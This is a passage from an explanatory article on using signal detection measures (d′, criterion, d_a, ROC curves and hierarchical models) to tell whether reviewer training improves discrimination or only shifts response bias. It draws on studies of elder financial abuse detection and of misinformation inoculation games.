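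Many courses teach reviewers a shared standard for what deserves a flag, which can raise the pooled d′ even if no reviewer becomes more sensitive. If this course brought both reviewers to a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the pooled d′ would rise from 0.71 to 1.09, while the average of the individual values would correctly stay at 1.09.

Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling data only from people with similar response bias and sensitivity, and they warn that pooling complicates statistical tests. Thirty reviewers who judge 40 items each don't provide 1,200 independent judgements, because a cautious reviewer is cautious on every item.

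Averaging avoids these problems but keeps the bias from the correction. It also exaggerates how much reviewers differ, because the spread of measured d′ values includes chance error. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (Vuorre, 2017) shows this with data from 48 people who each judged 300 words as previously seen or new. The individual d′ values had a standard deviation of 0.44, while a model that allowed for chance error estimated the true figure at 0.42. The gap is small because each person gave so many answers. With only 20 items of each kind, a true standard deviation of 0.42 would produce a measured one of about 0.60. Roughly half of the variance would then be chance error, so a ranking of reviewers based on such a test would depend largely on luck.

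### A probit model of each decision

A regression model can use every decision directly, without first reducing each reviewer to a corrected d′. Probit regression suits this purpose because it predicts the probability of a yes-or-no response from a bell curve, as the equal-variance model does. For one group tested before and after a course:

P(flag) = Φ(b₀ + b₁·item + b₂·after + b₃·item·after)

Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a distance back into a share. "Item" is +½ for an error item and −½ for a clean one, and "after" is 0 on the first test and 1 on the second.

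On the first test the formula gives z(H) = b₀ + ½b₁ and z(F) = b₀ − ½b₁. Their difference, d′, is b₁, and minus their average, c, is −b₀. On the second test d′ is b₁ + b₃ and c is −(b₀ + b₂). So b₃, the interaction of item type with training, is the change in d′, and b₂, the training term, is minus the change in c. For the two groups from the first example:

| | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
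| Group A | −0.29 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Group B | −0.29 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The meaning of b₂ depends on how item type is coded. R, a common statistics program, codes the two types as 0 and 1 by default. With this coding, the interaction is still the change in d′, but b₂ becomes the change in z(F), which measures how much more readily reviewers flag clean items. For group B, whose c changed although its false-alarm rate did not, b₂ would be 0 instead of 0.29. *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* (Samara, 2026) uses the 0 and 1 coding and gives the change in c as −b₂ − ½b₃.

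Adding an untrained group requires one more variable, "trained", which is 0 for untrained reviewers and 1 for trained ones on both tests, along with its interactions:

| Term | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| item | d′ of the untrained group on the first test |
| after | minus the untrained group's change in c |
| trained | minus the difference in c between the groups on the first test |
| item × after | the untrained group's change in d′ |
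| item × trained | the difference in d′ between the groups on the first test |
| after × trained | minus the extra change in c in the trained group |
| item × after × trained | the extra change in d′ in the trained group |

The last term, the three-way interaction, is the effect of the course on discrimination. If d′ rises from 1.00 to 1.10 without training and from 1.00 to 1.40 with it, this term is 0.30. The term above it, after × trained, is the effect on response bias. If c falls from 0.30 to 0.20 without training and from 0.30 to −0.10 with it, this term is also 0.30, which means the course lowered the criterion by 0.30.

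An interaction close to zero doesn't establish that discrimination stayed the same. Samara fits a similar model to simulated speed-dating data, in which men and women judge whether their partners are interested in them. She simulated the two groups to differ in criterion but not in d′. The estimated difference in d′ was −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.80 to 0.49. The estimate is close to the true value of zero, but the interval includes effects larger than most trainers could hope for. To claim that a course changed only response bias, researchers need an interval narrow enough to exclude any worthwhile gain in d′.

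### Random effects for reviewers and items

The model above wrongly treats all decisions as independent, even though each reviewer makes many decisions and many reviewers judge each item. Speed-dating data have the same structure, and Samara warns that ignoring it can make standard errors too small and produce false positives.

A mixed model handles this with random effects, which let reviewers and items depart from the average and estimate how widely they vary. Each reviewer gets their own general readiness to flag, their own d′, and their own change in both between the tests. Each item gets its own tendency to attract flags. Without that last effect, a clean document with odd phrasing that 25 reviewers flag would count as 25 separate pieces of evidence about clean documents. In R's notation, a basic version is

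flag ~ item * after * trained + (item * after | reviewer) + (1 | document)

If half the reviewers see each document on the first test and half on the second, the analyst can also let the effect of training vary from document to document. The interval for the course's effect then reflects the chance that other documents would have given a different result. If each document has a faulty and a sound version, the model can also give each document its own d′. *Generalized linear mixed modeling of signal detection theory*, a University of Victoria thesis, used a mixed model on memory data and found that response bias and sensitivity were correlated, especially across items, which separate calculations for each person would not have shown.

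The d′ from such a model is usually larger than one calculated by hand, because the model's units exclude the variation between items and the hand calculation's units include it. If items of the same type vary in how suspicious they look with a standard deviation of 0.5, the hand-calculated d′ equals the model's d′ divided by √(1 + 0.5²), so a hand-calculated value of 1.09 corresponds to about 1.22 in the model. Comparing a d′ from one method before training with a d′ from the other afterwards would therefore introduce a spurious gain or loss.

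### When a Bayesian version helps

Mixed models with many random effects often fail to converge, particularly when reviewers judge few items. A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same structure but adds prior distributions, which describe how plausible different values are before the data are seen. Samara's priors are loose and mainly keep the estimates away from absurd values. The prior for d′, for example, is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

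Neither kind of mixed model needs the log-linear correction, because both treat zero false alarms among 20 clean items as an ordinary outcome for a reviewer with a low false-alarm rate, and combine that record with the other reviewers' results. Suppose the average d′ is 1.2, reviewers' true d′ values have a standard deviation of 0.42, and one reviewer scores 2.2 on a test with a standard error of 0.43. The two sources of variation are about equal, so the model estimates that reviewer's d′ at 1.7, roughly halfway between the average and the raw score. Vuorre explains that this adjustment, called shrinkage, is largest for the most extreme scores and tends to improve predictions. It makes the model's estimates a fairer basis than raw scores for decisions about individuals.

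The Bayesian version helps most when tests are short, several reviewers have rates of 0 or 1, or reviewers completed different numbers of items. It may make little difference with long, balanced tests. In Vuorre's memory data, averaging the individual values gave a d′ of 1.18 with a standard error of 0.06, and the hierarchical model gave 1.17 with 0.07. Samara considers an ordinary mixed model a reasonable alternative. A t-test on the reviewers' changes in d′ is a useful check on either model.

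Priors matter more in small studies. A prior concentrated near zero will lower the estimate of a real gain, and one centred on a large gain will push the estimate towards it. The analyst should choose the prior for the three-way interaction before seeing the results, centre it on zero, and repeat the analysis with a wider and a narrower one. The analyst can also simulate data to estimate in advance how precise the planned study is likely to be. Samara demonstrates this with 40 people who judge 10 partners each, but her example tracks the precision of the flagging threshold in a simplified model. A trainer should simulate the three-way interaction, which needs far more data. All these models also assume that the evidence is equally spread for error and clean items. If it isn't, a change in response bias alone can produce an interaction.

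## When d′ misleads and confidence ratings are needed

Suppose clean items have an average suspiciousness of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1, while error items average 1.5 and have a spread of 0.8. A reviewer flags everything above a threshold of 1.0, then takes a course that only lowers the threshold to 0.25. The first two rows of this table show the result. The last two show the result when error items have a spread of 1.25 instead.

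| Spread of error items | Threshold | H | F | d′ | d_a | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 73% | 16% | 1.63 | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 94% | 40% | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | 66% | 16% | 1.40 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 84% | 40% | 1.25 | 1.33 | 0.83 |

The course doesn't move either curve, so discrimination is the same before and after. But d′ rises by 0.19 in the first case and falls by 0.15 in the second. The measures in the last two columns, which account for the spreads, don't change.

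The error comes from adding distances in different units. z(F) is the threshold's distance from the average clean item in units of the clean items' spread, and z(H) is its distance from the average error item in units of the error items' spread. Lowering the threshold by 0.75 raises z(F) by 0.75, but it raises z(H) by 0.94 (0.75/0.8) in the first case and by 0.60 (0.75/1.25) in the second. The two changes cancel in d′ only if the spreads are equal.

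A control group doesn't solve this problem, because its threshold doesn't change while the trained group's does. If each test has 40 items of each kind, and reviewers vary as much as in the earlier sample-size table, a comparison of 20 trained and 20 untrained reviewers would show a significant "gain" in the first case about 15% of the time. With 300 reviewers in each group, that would rise to about 95%.

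The second case can hide real learning. If the course also moved the average error item from 1.5 to 1.69, d′ would be 1.40 before and after, and the trainer would conclude that nobody had learned anything.

In other detection tasks, the items people are looking for usually have the wider spread. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, analysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether a visual target was present. On average, the spread was 1.52 times as wide with a target as without one. The average d′ was 1.85, 29% above the average d_a of 1.43, and in ten of the datasets the excess was larger for people with stricter criteria. Unequal spread may not explain all of the excess, since people's confidence was also less informative about their accuracy than the equal-variance model predicts.

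Miyoshi and colleagues also plot a case with a spread of 1.5 and a d_a of 0.39, where d′ falls to zero if the threshold is low enough. At that point the observer says "present" on 84% of trials of either kind and seems unable to tell the two kinds apart.

In a reviewing test that mixes glaring errors with subtle ones, the error items probably have the wider spread. If the planted errors are nearly identical and the documents vary greatly, the error-free items may have the wider spread.

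### Several ROC points from one test

Confidence ratings can reveal the spread. Suppose the reviewer with the threshold of 1.0 rates each item as surely, probably or possibly faulty, or as possibly, probably or surely sound. The analyst first counts only "surely faulty" as a flag and calculates both rates, then adds "probably faulty" and calculates them again, and so on. Six ratings give five points on the ROC curve. With error items of spread 0.8, they might be:

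| Ratings counted as flags | F | H | z(F) | z(H) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surely faulty | 2% | 27% | −2.00 | −0.63 |
| Also probably faulty | 7% | 50% | −1.50 | 0.00 |
| Also possibly faulty | 16% | 73% | −1.00 | 0.63 |
| Also possibly sound | 40% | 94% | −0.25 | 1.56 |
| All but surely sound | 69% | 99% | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The third and fourth rows correspond to the two thresholds from the first table, so this one test shows what the reviewer would do with the lower threshold.

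If both kinds of item follow bell curves, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line, the zROC. Its slope, s, is the spread of the clean items divided by the spread of the error items. Here z(H) rises by 3.13 from the first row to the last while z(F) rises by 2.50, so s is 1.25, or 1/0.8. A slope of 1 means the spreads are equal, and a slope below 1 means the error items have the wider spread. Real points scatter around the line, so analysts normally use software to fit the model to all the ratings at once.

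With the slope known, d_a is

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Multiplying z(F) by s puts both distances in the same units, and the square root converts the result to units of the root mean square of the two spreads, which is a kind of average. The third row gives 0.883 × (0.625 + 1.25), or 1.66, and all the other rows give the same value. When s is 1, d_a equals d′.

The area under the smooth curve follows directly from d_a:

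AUC = Φ(d_a/√2)

For a d_a of 1.66 this gives 0.88, so the reviewer would pick the faulty item from a pair about 88% of the time.

Another way to calculate the area is to join the points and the two corners with straight lines and add up the strips beneath them. Each strip's area is its width times the average of its two heights. This method doesn't assume bell curves, but straight lines run below a bowed curve, and how much area they miss depends on where the points are. The five points above give an area of 0.868. If the reviewer lowered all five cut-offs by 0.75, the area would be 0.863, so response bias slightly affects even this measure.

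Ratings also have problems. People's confidence about one item tends to carry over to the next. One laboratory reported in 2009 that a six-point scale made memory judgements less accurate than yes-or-no answers, although a later re-analysis found no difference. Even if reviewers recognise errors in an all-or-nothing way, they may spread their answers over several ratings. This can bend a ROC that would otherwise be straight, so a bowed curve doesn't prove that the evidence is graded.

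When ratings are impractical, Miyoshi and colleagues suggest using response times instead and treating faster answers as more confident. In their data, d_a values from response times and from ratings had an average correlation of 0.88, but the tasks used images shown briefly. The time a reviewer takes over a document depends heavily on its length, so response times would probably work only for short items of similar length.

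### A′ and B″

Researchers who distrust the bell curves often turn to A′ for discrimination and B″ for response bias. Both need only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and both have a reputation for making no assumptions. When H is at least as large as F, they are

A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F)/[4H(1 − F)]

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)]/[H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

A′ is meant to approximate the area under the ROC curve but, like H − F and percent correct, assumes that the curve has a particular shape. *Stop using d′ and start using da* (Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, 2024) explains that the assumptions behind A′ change with ability. A′ fits one family of distributions when discrimination is poor and another when discrimination is good.

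In the first table, A′ hardly changes when error items have a spread of 0.8 (0.867 to 0.869), but it falls from 0.837 to 0.814 when the spread is 1.25. Seeing only the first case could therefore mislead a trainer into thinking that A′ solves the problem.

B″ is positive when a reviewer leans towards passing items and negative when the reviewer leans towards flagging them, but it also depends on ability. A reviewer who flags 90% of all items, faulty or sound, has a B″ of exactly 0, which is supposed to mean no leaning. The criterion, c, is −1.28, which reflects the lean towards flagging. If this reviewer learned to catch 97% of errors, with false alarms still at 90%, B″ would drop to −0.51, wrongly suggesting that the lean towards flagging was new.

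### How often the wrong measure finds a difference

Rotello, Masson and Verde (2008) simulated experiments in *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures* to see how much this matters in practice. They compared d′, A′, percent correct and two versions of a rank correlation called gamma. The measures had similar chances of detecting a real difference in ability, but they often showed differences that didn't exist. These false positives were least common when a measure's assumptions matched how the data were generated.

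Levi and colleagues repeated and extended this work, simulating 10,000 experiments for each of 1,476 combinations of settings. Each experiment compared two conditions with identical impressions of the items but different cut-offs, so a sound measure should show a significant difference only about 5% of the time. The false-positive rate of d′ was about 5% when the spreads were equal, but when they were unequal it rose with the size of the experiment, reaching 98% to 100% with 100 participants and 256 trials per condition. H − F worked only for all-or-nothing evidence, and A′ worked for none of the kinds of evidence tested.

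Their version of d_a uses a separate slope for each person. Its rate stayed near 5% when the evidence followed bell curves, whether their spreads were equal or unequal. It did worse when the evidence did not follow bell curves, and when many participants each did few trials. With 100 participants and 64 trials per condition, for example, the rate was about 10%, because a slope estimated from few ratings is imprecise.

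Simulations show how a measure behaves only if the simulated evidence is realistic, so the second part of *Stop using d′ and start using da* tests the measures on people. Online participants studied two lists of words, and after each list they rated 126 words as old or new on a six-point scale. Half the words were old on both tests, but the instructions asked people to aim for 30% "old" answers on one test and 70% on the other. They gave 41% and 60%. The average ROC curves for the two tests overlapped, which suggests that memory was equally good in both. The average slope was 0.80.

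Levi and colleagues then divided the 960 participants they analysed into smaller "experiments" at random, 5,000 times for each size, and counted how often each measure found a significant difference in memory:

| People per experiment | d_a | d′ | A′ | H − F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 4.7% | 12.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| 48 | 6.1% | 23.7% | 21.9% | 27.0% |
| 96 | 8.9% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 51.8% |
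| 192 | 14.6% | 79.0% | 75.7% | 85.5% |

This is good evidence that d_a is the safest of the four for recognition memory, but weaker evidence that it is safe in large studies. Levi and colleagues attribute the 14.6% to imprecise slopes and suggest a stricter significance level, such as 2.5% with about 100 people. But all the experiments reuse the same 960 people, and the only evidence that their memory was equally good in both tests is a comparison of two average curves. A small real difference in memory would also produce significant results more often in larger groups.

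The analysis excluded 525 of the 1,485 participants, 269 of them because they used too few of the ratings to give a usable slope. In a training study, excluding that many reviewers would be serious if the course affected how they used the scale, because the trained and untrained groups would no longer be comparable.

Second, the simulations averaged each person's slopes across the two conditions. Averaging makes sense if only the threshold has moved. But a course could make some kinds of error obvious and leave others as hard to detect as before, which would widen the spread of error items, so the analyst should also estimate the slope separately for each test and each group.

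With 40 items of each kind, the slope estimate for each reviewer will be rough. A mixed model that predicts the ratings instead of the yes-or-no answers, and allows error items their own spread, can pool information across reviewers. Levi and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured how well d_a detects real differences, so a non-significant change in d_a is not good evidence that a course failed.

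### False interactions without a change in response bias

Comparing trained and control reviewers tests for an interaction, meaning a larger gain in one group than in the other. The wrong measure can produce an interaction even if nobody's response bias changes.

Suppose novices and experienced reviewers take the same course, the equal-variance model is correct, and everyone keeps a criterion of 0:

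| | d′ before | d′ after | Gain in d′ | H − F before | H − F after | Gain in H − F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Experienced reviewers | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

An analyst who used H − F, or percent correct, would report that novices benefited more. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make with d′. If reviewers recognise errors in an all-or-nothing way, H − F is the right measure, and a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 is the same gain as a rise from 0.70 to 0.80. But in d′ the first gain is 0.30 and the second is 0.49, so the better group seems to have learned more.

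Random assignment removes much of this danger. If trained and untrained reviewers start with equal ability, the interaction depends only on which group is better at the end. As long as both groups are equally inclined to flag, every measure that rises with ability ranks them in the same order. The choice of measure still affects the size of the gain but not its direction.

That protection disappears when the groups start at different levels, as happens when people volunteer for the course or when the analyst asks who benefited most. A claim that a course helps weak reviewers more than strong ones therefore needs support from ROC curves, or at least the same result on several measures. Even the right measure can fail if the strong reviewers start near a perfect score, because they have little room to show a gain.

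### What a change in the criterion can mean

As group A's results illustrated, a lower c could mean that reviewers lowered their threshold or that every item came to look more suspicious. Better measures of discrimination can't distinguish the two. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* how often researchers overlook the second possibility. For example, in one experiment two moving discs met and either passed through or bounced off each other, and a sound as they met made people answer "bounce" more often. The sound changed c but not d′, so the experimenters concluded that it had affected people's decisions rather than what they saw.

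Witt and colleagues showed why this doesn't follow by simulating an illusion that definitely changes what people see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails and shorter with inward-pointing ones. Simulated observers judged whether lines of 5 or 7 centimetres were long. The tails shifted the perceived length of both lines by about 13%, while the observers' threshold stayed at 6 centimetres. The illusion affected only c. When the simulation shifted the threshold instead of the perceived lengths, d′ and c were much the same as before.

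With c as defined here, a shift in only one kind of item can change c even if the threshold stays where it was. In Group B, only the error items moved, yet c went from 0.29 to 0 because the midpoint moved. Witt and colleagues say the ambiguity arises only when both kinds of item shift, but that isn't true of this definition of c. The false-alarm rate is a better guide in a case like Group B's, since it stays the same if neither the threshold nor the clean items have moved.

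To find the cause, a trainer has to look beyond the test scores. The trainer could tell reviewers the error rate, pay them for correct decisions, and see whether the extra false alarms disappear. This gives reviewers who flag more as a precaution a reason to stop, but those who believe that sound items are faulty will go on flagging them. The result would only be suggestive, because people tend to adjust their thresholds less than they should.

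### What yes-or-no answers can still show

Many existing tests did not collect confidence ratings, but their results can still show better discrimination. If the hit rate rose and the false-alarm rate did not, the new point lies above the old ROC curve, whatever the curve's shape. Only better discrimination can explain that, apart from chance or an easier second test, at least for the range of thresholds that the reviewers used.

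If the hit rate and false-alarm rate both rose, whether sensitivity improved depends on the unknown slope. The analyst can try a range of slopes in the formula for d_a and check whether the gain remains. This table shows the results for groups A and B and for a course that raises the hit rate from 60% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 30%. The calculations assume bell curves and the same slope before and after training.

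| Assumed slope | Gain in d_a, group A (80%, 40%) | Gain in d_a, 80% and 30% | Gain in d_a, group B (80%, 20%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 1.25 | −0.13 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | −0.23 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

The conclusion that Group A's course taught nothing holds only if error items and clean items have equal spreads. Group A's result is a gain if error items have the wider spread and a loss if clean items do.

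The gain disappears when the slope equals the rise in z(H) divided by the rise in z(F). This break-even slope is 1 for group A and 0.588/0.317, or 1.85, for the course in the middle column. The course's gain is therefore real unless the spread of clean items is at least 1.85 times that of error items. Slopes that high would be surprising, given the averages of about 0.8 in recognition memory and 0.7 in visual detection, although neither task is much like reviewing. The break-even slope takes a minute to calculate, and readers can use it to judge how far the conclusion depends on equal spreads.

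A group told only to be more suspicious can help estimate the actual slope. If the instruction changed nothing but the threshold, that group and the untrained group lie on the same curve. In the earlier example, the suspicious group had a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, and the untrained group had rates of 60% and 20%, which give a slope of 0.330/0.317, or 1.04. Two points so close together give only a rough estimate. Asking a new sample of untrained reviewers to rate the same items would give a better one, and this can be done long after the original test.

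## What training changed in other detection tasks

### Recognising the financial abuse of older people

*Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse* (Harries, Yang and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a short online course could help 154 students of medicine, occupational therapy, social work and physiotherapy notice when someone is taking an older person's money. The students read short scenarios that described the financial problem, who had noticed it, and the older person's age, health, mental capacity and living situation. For each scenario, they rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that abuse was occurring.

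All 154 students first rated 28 scenarios. Then 78 of them, chosen at random, studied material on how experts weigh the information in such scenarios, with most emphasis on the type of financial problem and the person's mental capacity. The other 76 got no training. Both groups then rated 15 more scenarios. The table gives the published averages and a d′ calculated from the average rates.

| | H | F | A′ | c | d′ from average rates |
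| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained, first test | 67% | 41% | 0.71 | −0.12 | 0.67 |
| Trained, second test | 85% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.34 | 1.19 |
| Untrained, first test | 69% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| Untrained, second test | 69% | 33% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.94 |

A′, the measure of discrimination that Harries and colleagues chose, rose by 0.05 in both the trained and the untrained students. The trained students caught 18 more cases in every 100 with only three more false alarms, which would look like a clear success without the last two rows of the table. The untrained students caught as many cases as before with 11 fewer false alarms in every 100, perhaps because the second set was easier or because they had practised. The two groups' criteria moved in opposite directions, and the trained students ended up significantly readier to say "at risk" (p = 0.001).

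The course may still have improved discrimination a little. Calculated from the average rates, d′ rose by 0.52 with training and 0.29 without it. The difference of 0.23 probably overstates the benefit, because averaging rates lowers d′ more when people differ more in how freely they flag, and the untrained students differed more on the second test (their criteria had a standard deviation of 0.87, against 0.63 for the trained students). A′ is also an imperfect measure, and its final difference of 0.01 between the groups has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.05. The second test had only five abuse scenarios, too few to settle the question with either measure.

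The criteria also depend on how the researchers turned ratings into flags. Students gave ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, and a rating counted as "at risk" if it was above the upper 95% confidence limit of the novices' own mean. For all the students together, this limit was 58.75 on the first test and 64.00 on the second. If Harries and colleagues applied it to both groups, as the published rates suggest, then higher ratings from the trained students raised the limit for everyone. The untrained students' criterion would then have become more cautious even though their mean certainty rose from 59.15 to 61.41. The comparison between the groups on the second test is still fair, because the same limit applied to both, but the untrained group's shift towards caution may be mostly an artefact of the higher limit.

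Harries and colleagues also had no independent record of which scenarios involved abuse, so they used the judgements of 33 experienced professionals, chosen from 152 for being consistent and responsive to changes in the information. A scenario counted as abuse if these experts' mean certainty was above 73.4. Their average over the first 28 scenarios was 70.6, so many of the "clean" scenarios must have looked fairly suspicious to them too, and some of the false alarms may have been reasonable concerns. The course also taught the experts' way of judging, and participants were then scored on how well they agreed with the experts.

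Harries and colleagues acknowledge that the gain came from a shift in how readily the students said "at risk", and they argue that more unfounded suspicions may be preferable to more undetected abuse. They also report that judgements were more efficient after training, based on ROC curves. But they drew each curve from a single pair of rates, so the curves add little information beyond the table. The students' original ratings would allow a better test, because an AUC could be calculated for each person without choosing a cut-off. Someone could still do this, since the data are in a public archive.

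### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

The largest body of evidence on training and response bias comes from games such as Bad News. Their designers call them "inoculation" because players meet a weakened dose of manipulation that is meant to protect them against the real thing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham searched for studies with ratings of both true and false news and raw data they could obtain. Of 41 candidates, five papers qualified, with 17,867 participants in all. Four tested Bad News. The fifth tested Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 that teaches three manipulation techniques instead of the six in Bad News.

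Jon Roozenbeek, Melisa Basol, Rakoen Maertens, Sander van der Linden and colleagues ran the original experiments and concluded that the games worked. Some of their analyses left out the true items. In the 2020 experiment with a Tetris control group, for example, people rated 18 false items and three true ones, but the published paper did not mention the true ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated each person's AUC and a measure of response bias called B″D, a relative of B″. It runs from −1 to 1, and in their analysis a higher value means a stronger leaning towards calling news false. These are the results for the eight groups who played one of the games:

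| Game and study | People | AUC before | AUC after | B″D before | B″D after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020, compared with Tetris | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Bad News, 2020, headline set A | 480 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Bad News, 2020, headline set B | 480 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Bad News, 2021, experiment 1 | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
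| Bad News, 2021, experiment 2 | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Go Viral!, 2021, study 1 | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Go Viral!, 2021, study 2 | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Where people took several tests after the game, the "after" figure is the average of those tests. The leaning towards "false" grew in every row, and the increase was statistically significant in all but set B. The changes in AUC were much smaller, and were statistically significant only in the 2019 study and the two Go Viral! studies.

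Modirrousta-Galian and Higham discount the 2019 result because of the ceiling problem already described. The two true items were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Before the game, the average rating was 6.10 out of 7 for the true items and 2.61 for the invented false items. The 2020 experiment with a Tetris group used true items that were as obscure as the false ones, such as one about Super Bowl ratings hitting a ten-year low. People gave true items the top rating about 10% of the time in that experiment, compared with 60% in 2019, and the gain in AUC was no longer significant.

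The two headline sets support this explanation to some extent. In set A, true and false headlines were rated 4.50 and 2.73 on average before the game, so people were fairly unsure about the true ones. The game made them lean towards "false". In set B the averages were further apart, at 5.08 and 2.60, and nothing changed significantly. The game seems to make people doubt headlines they had no firm opinion about.

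In the second Go Viral! study, discrimination immediately after the game was the same as before (p = 0.97). The gain appeared only a week later, when everyone rated new headlines. People who had played Tetris also improved at that point, so the gain evidently came from the new headlines being easier.

To combine the results, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compared the eight groups with five control groups, who played Tetris or no game. The figures are standardised changes between the tests:

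| | Played the game | Control | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = 0.61) |
| Leaning towards "false" (B″D) | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = 0.01) |

These results are good evidence that the games made people more suspicious, but much weaker evidence that they taught nothing. The p-value of 0.61 implies a 95% interval for the difference in discrimination of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which doesn't rule out a worthwhile gain. Even without the last Go Viral! study, AUC rose in six of the seven remaining groups and fell in none. The set A gain was not significant, but its effect size (d = 0.16) was almost the same as in the 2019 study (0.17), which had 28 times as many people. I read these results as showing that any gain in discrimination is small, not that it is zero.

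The shift towards suspicion did not always last. In the second 2021 experiment, it had faded nine weeks after the game. In the first, it persisted after 13 weeks, but those players had taken three other tests since the game, and repeated testing may have sustained it. By week 13, the Tetris players had also become more suspicious.

The tests themselves could have caused some of the suspicion. In most of the Bad News studies, false items outnumbered true ones by at least three to one, so people may have learned during the first test that "false" was usually the right answer. This imbalance can't explain the Go Viral! results, since half the items in those studies were true. It also can't easily explain why the Tetris players, who saw the same items, shifted less.

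The games may simply work as a warning. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Tetris players got no such warning, so even the extra suspicion in these studies may have little to do with the techniques the games teach.

Researchers outside the original team have found much the same. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports four replications of the 2020 Tetris experiment, each run by a different team of psychology students and using more true items than the original. In all four, playing Bad News lowered belief in false tweets, as the original paper had reported, but it also lowered belief in true tweets by the same amount or nearly so. ROC analyses showed that players became more inclined to judge tweets false, while their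 discrimination changed little, if at all.

### A larger re-analysis with the opposite result

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall. Their co-authors include van der Linden, who also co-authored the experiments in dispute, and Stephan Lewandowsky, who had earlier summarised Rotello, Heit and Dubé's warning about mistaking response bias for ability.

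Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's re-analysis covered only two games, while Simchon and colleagues' also covered short videos that explain manipulation techniques. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a score for each person, reduced each group to an average change, and compared 13 of these averages. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model. Their re-analysis had more data and lost less of it in averaging, so it had a much better chance of detecting a small gain.

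The two sets of results on discrimination may be compatible, because a small true improvement would look like noise in a comparison of 13 groups but could show clearly across 33 experiments. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* also points to a small effect. It combined 12 results on how well people separate credible from non-credible content and found an average gain of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.28). But studies in this field have usually scored discernment by subtracting mean ratings, so response bias may have inflated or reduced that figure.

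The results on response bias are harder to reconcile, since one analysis found a clear shift towards suspicion and the other found none. Adding videos might dilute a shift that occurs mainly with games. In an experiment with 1,583 people, three short videos about polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts all helped people notice manipulative content without changing how they saw other content, but only the polarisation video significantly increased the difference between the two. However, Simchon and colleagues report no added bias from the games either, so the videos can't be the whole explanation. The items in the added studies may matter more, if true items were more common in them or easier to recognise.

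Stafford's newsletter article about the dispute, *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes the main ROC plot by Simchon and colleagues, in which the trained group's curve bows further towards the top left than the control group's along its whole length. Stafford praises the open data, open code and preregistration, and says the result moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works.

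His main reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the research group that developed the interventions. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically clear signs of being false, combining them will not remove it, and they should count for less than 33 independent experiments would.

Stafford counters them with a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and found more scepticism without better discrimination. But that study tested approaches such as media-literacy tips, so it is better evidence about misinformation training in general than about these games. The replications in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* test the games more directly, and their results support the critics. The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides agreed on one set of true and false items before collecting more data.

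### Warning signs that also appear in sound items

Stafford's worry about unrealistic items suggests how both sides could be right. Inoculation teaches people to recognise warning signs, such as polarising or frightening language. How much this helps depends on how often the signs appear in false items and in true ones.

Suppose a course makes every item with a certain sign look half a standard deviation more suspicious and leaves other items unchanged. The average effect on each kind of item is then half a standard deviation multiplied by the share of items with the sign:

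| False items with the sign | True items with the sign | Added suspicion, false items | Added suspicion, true items | Added separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
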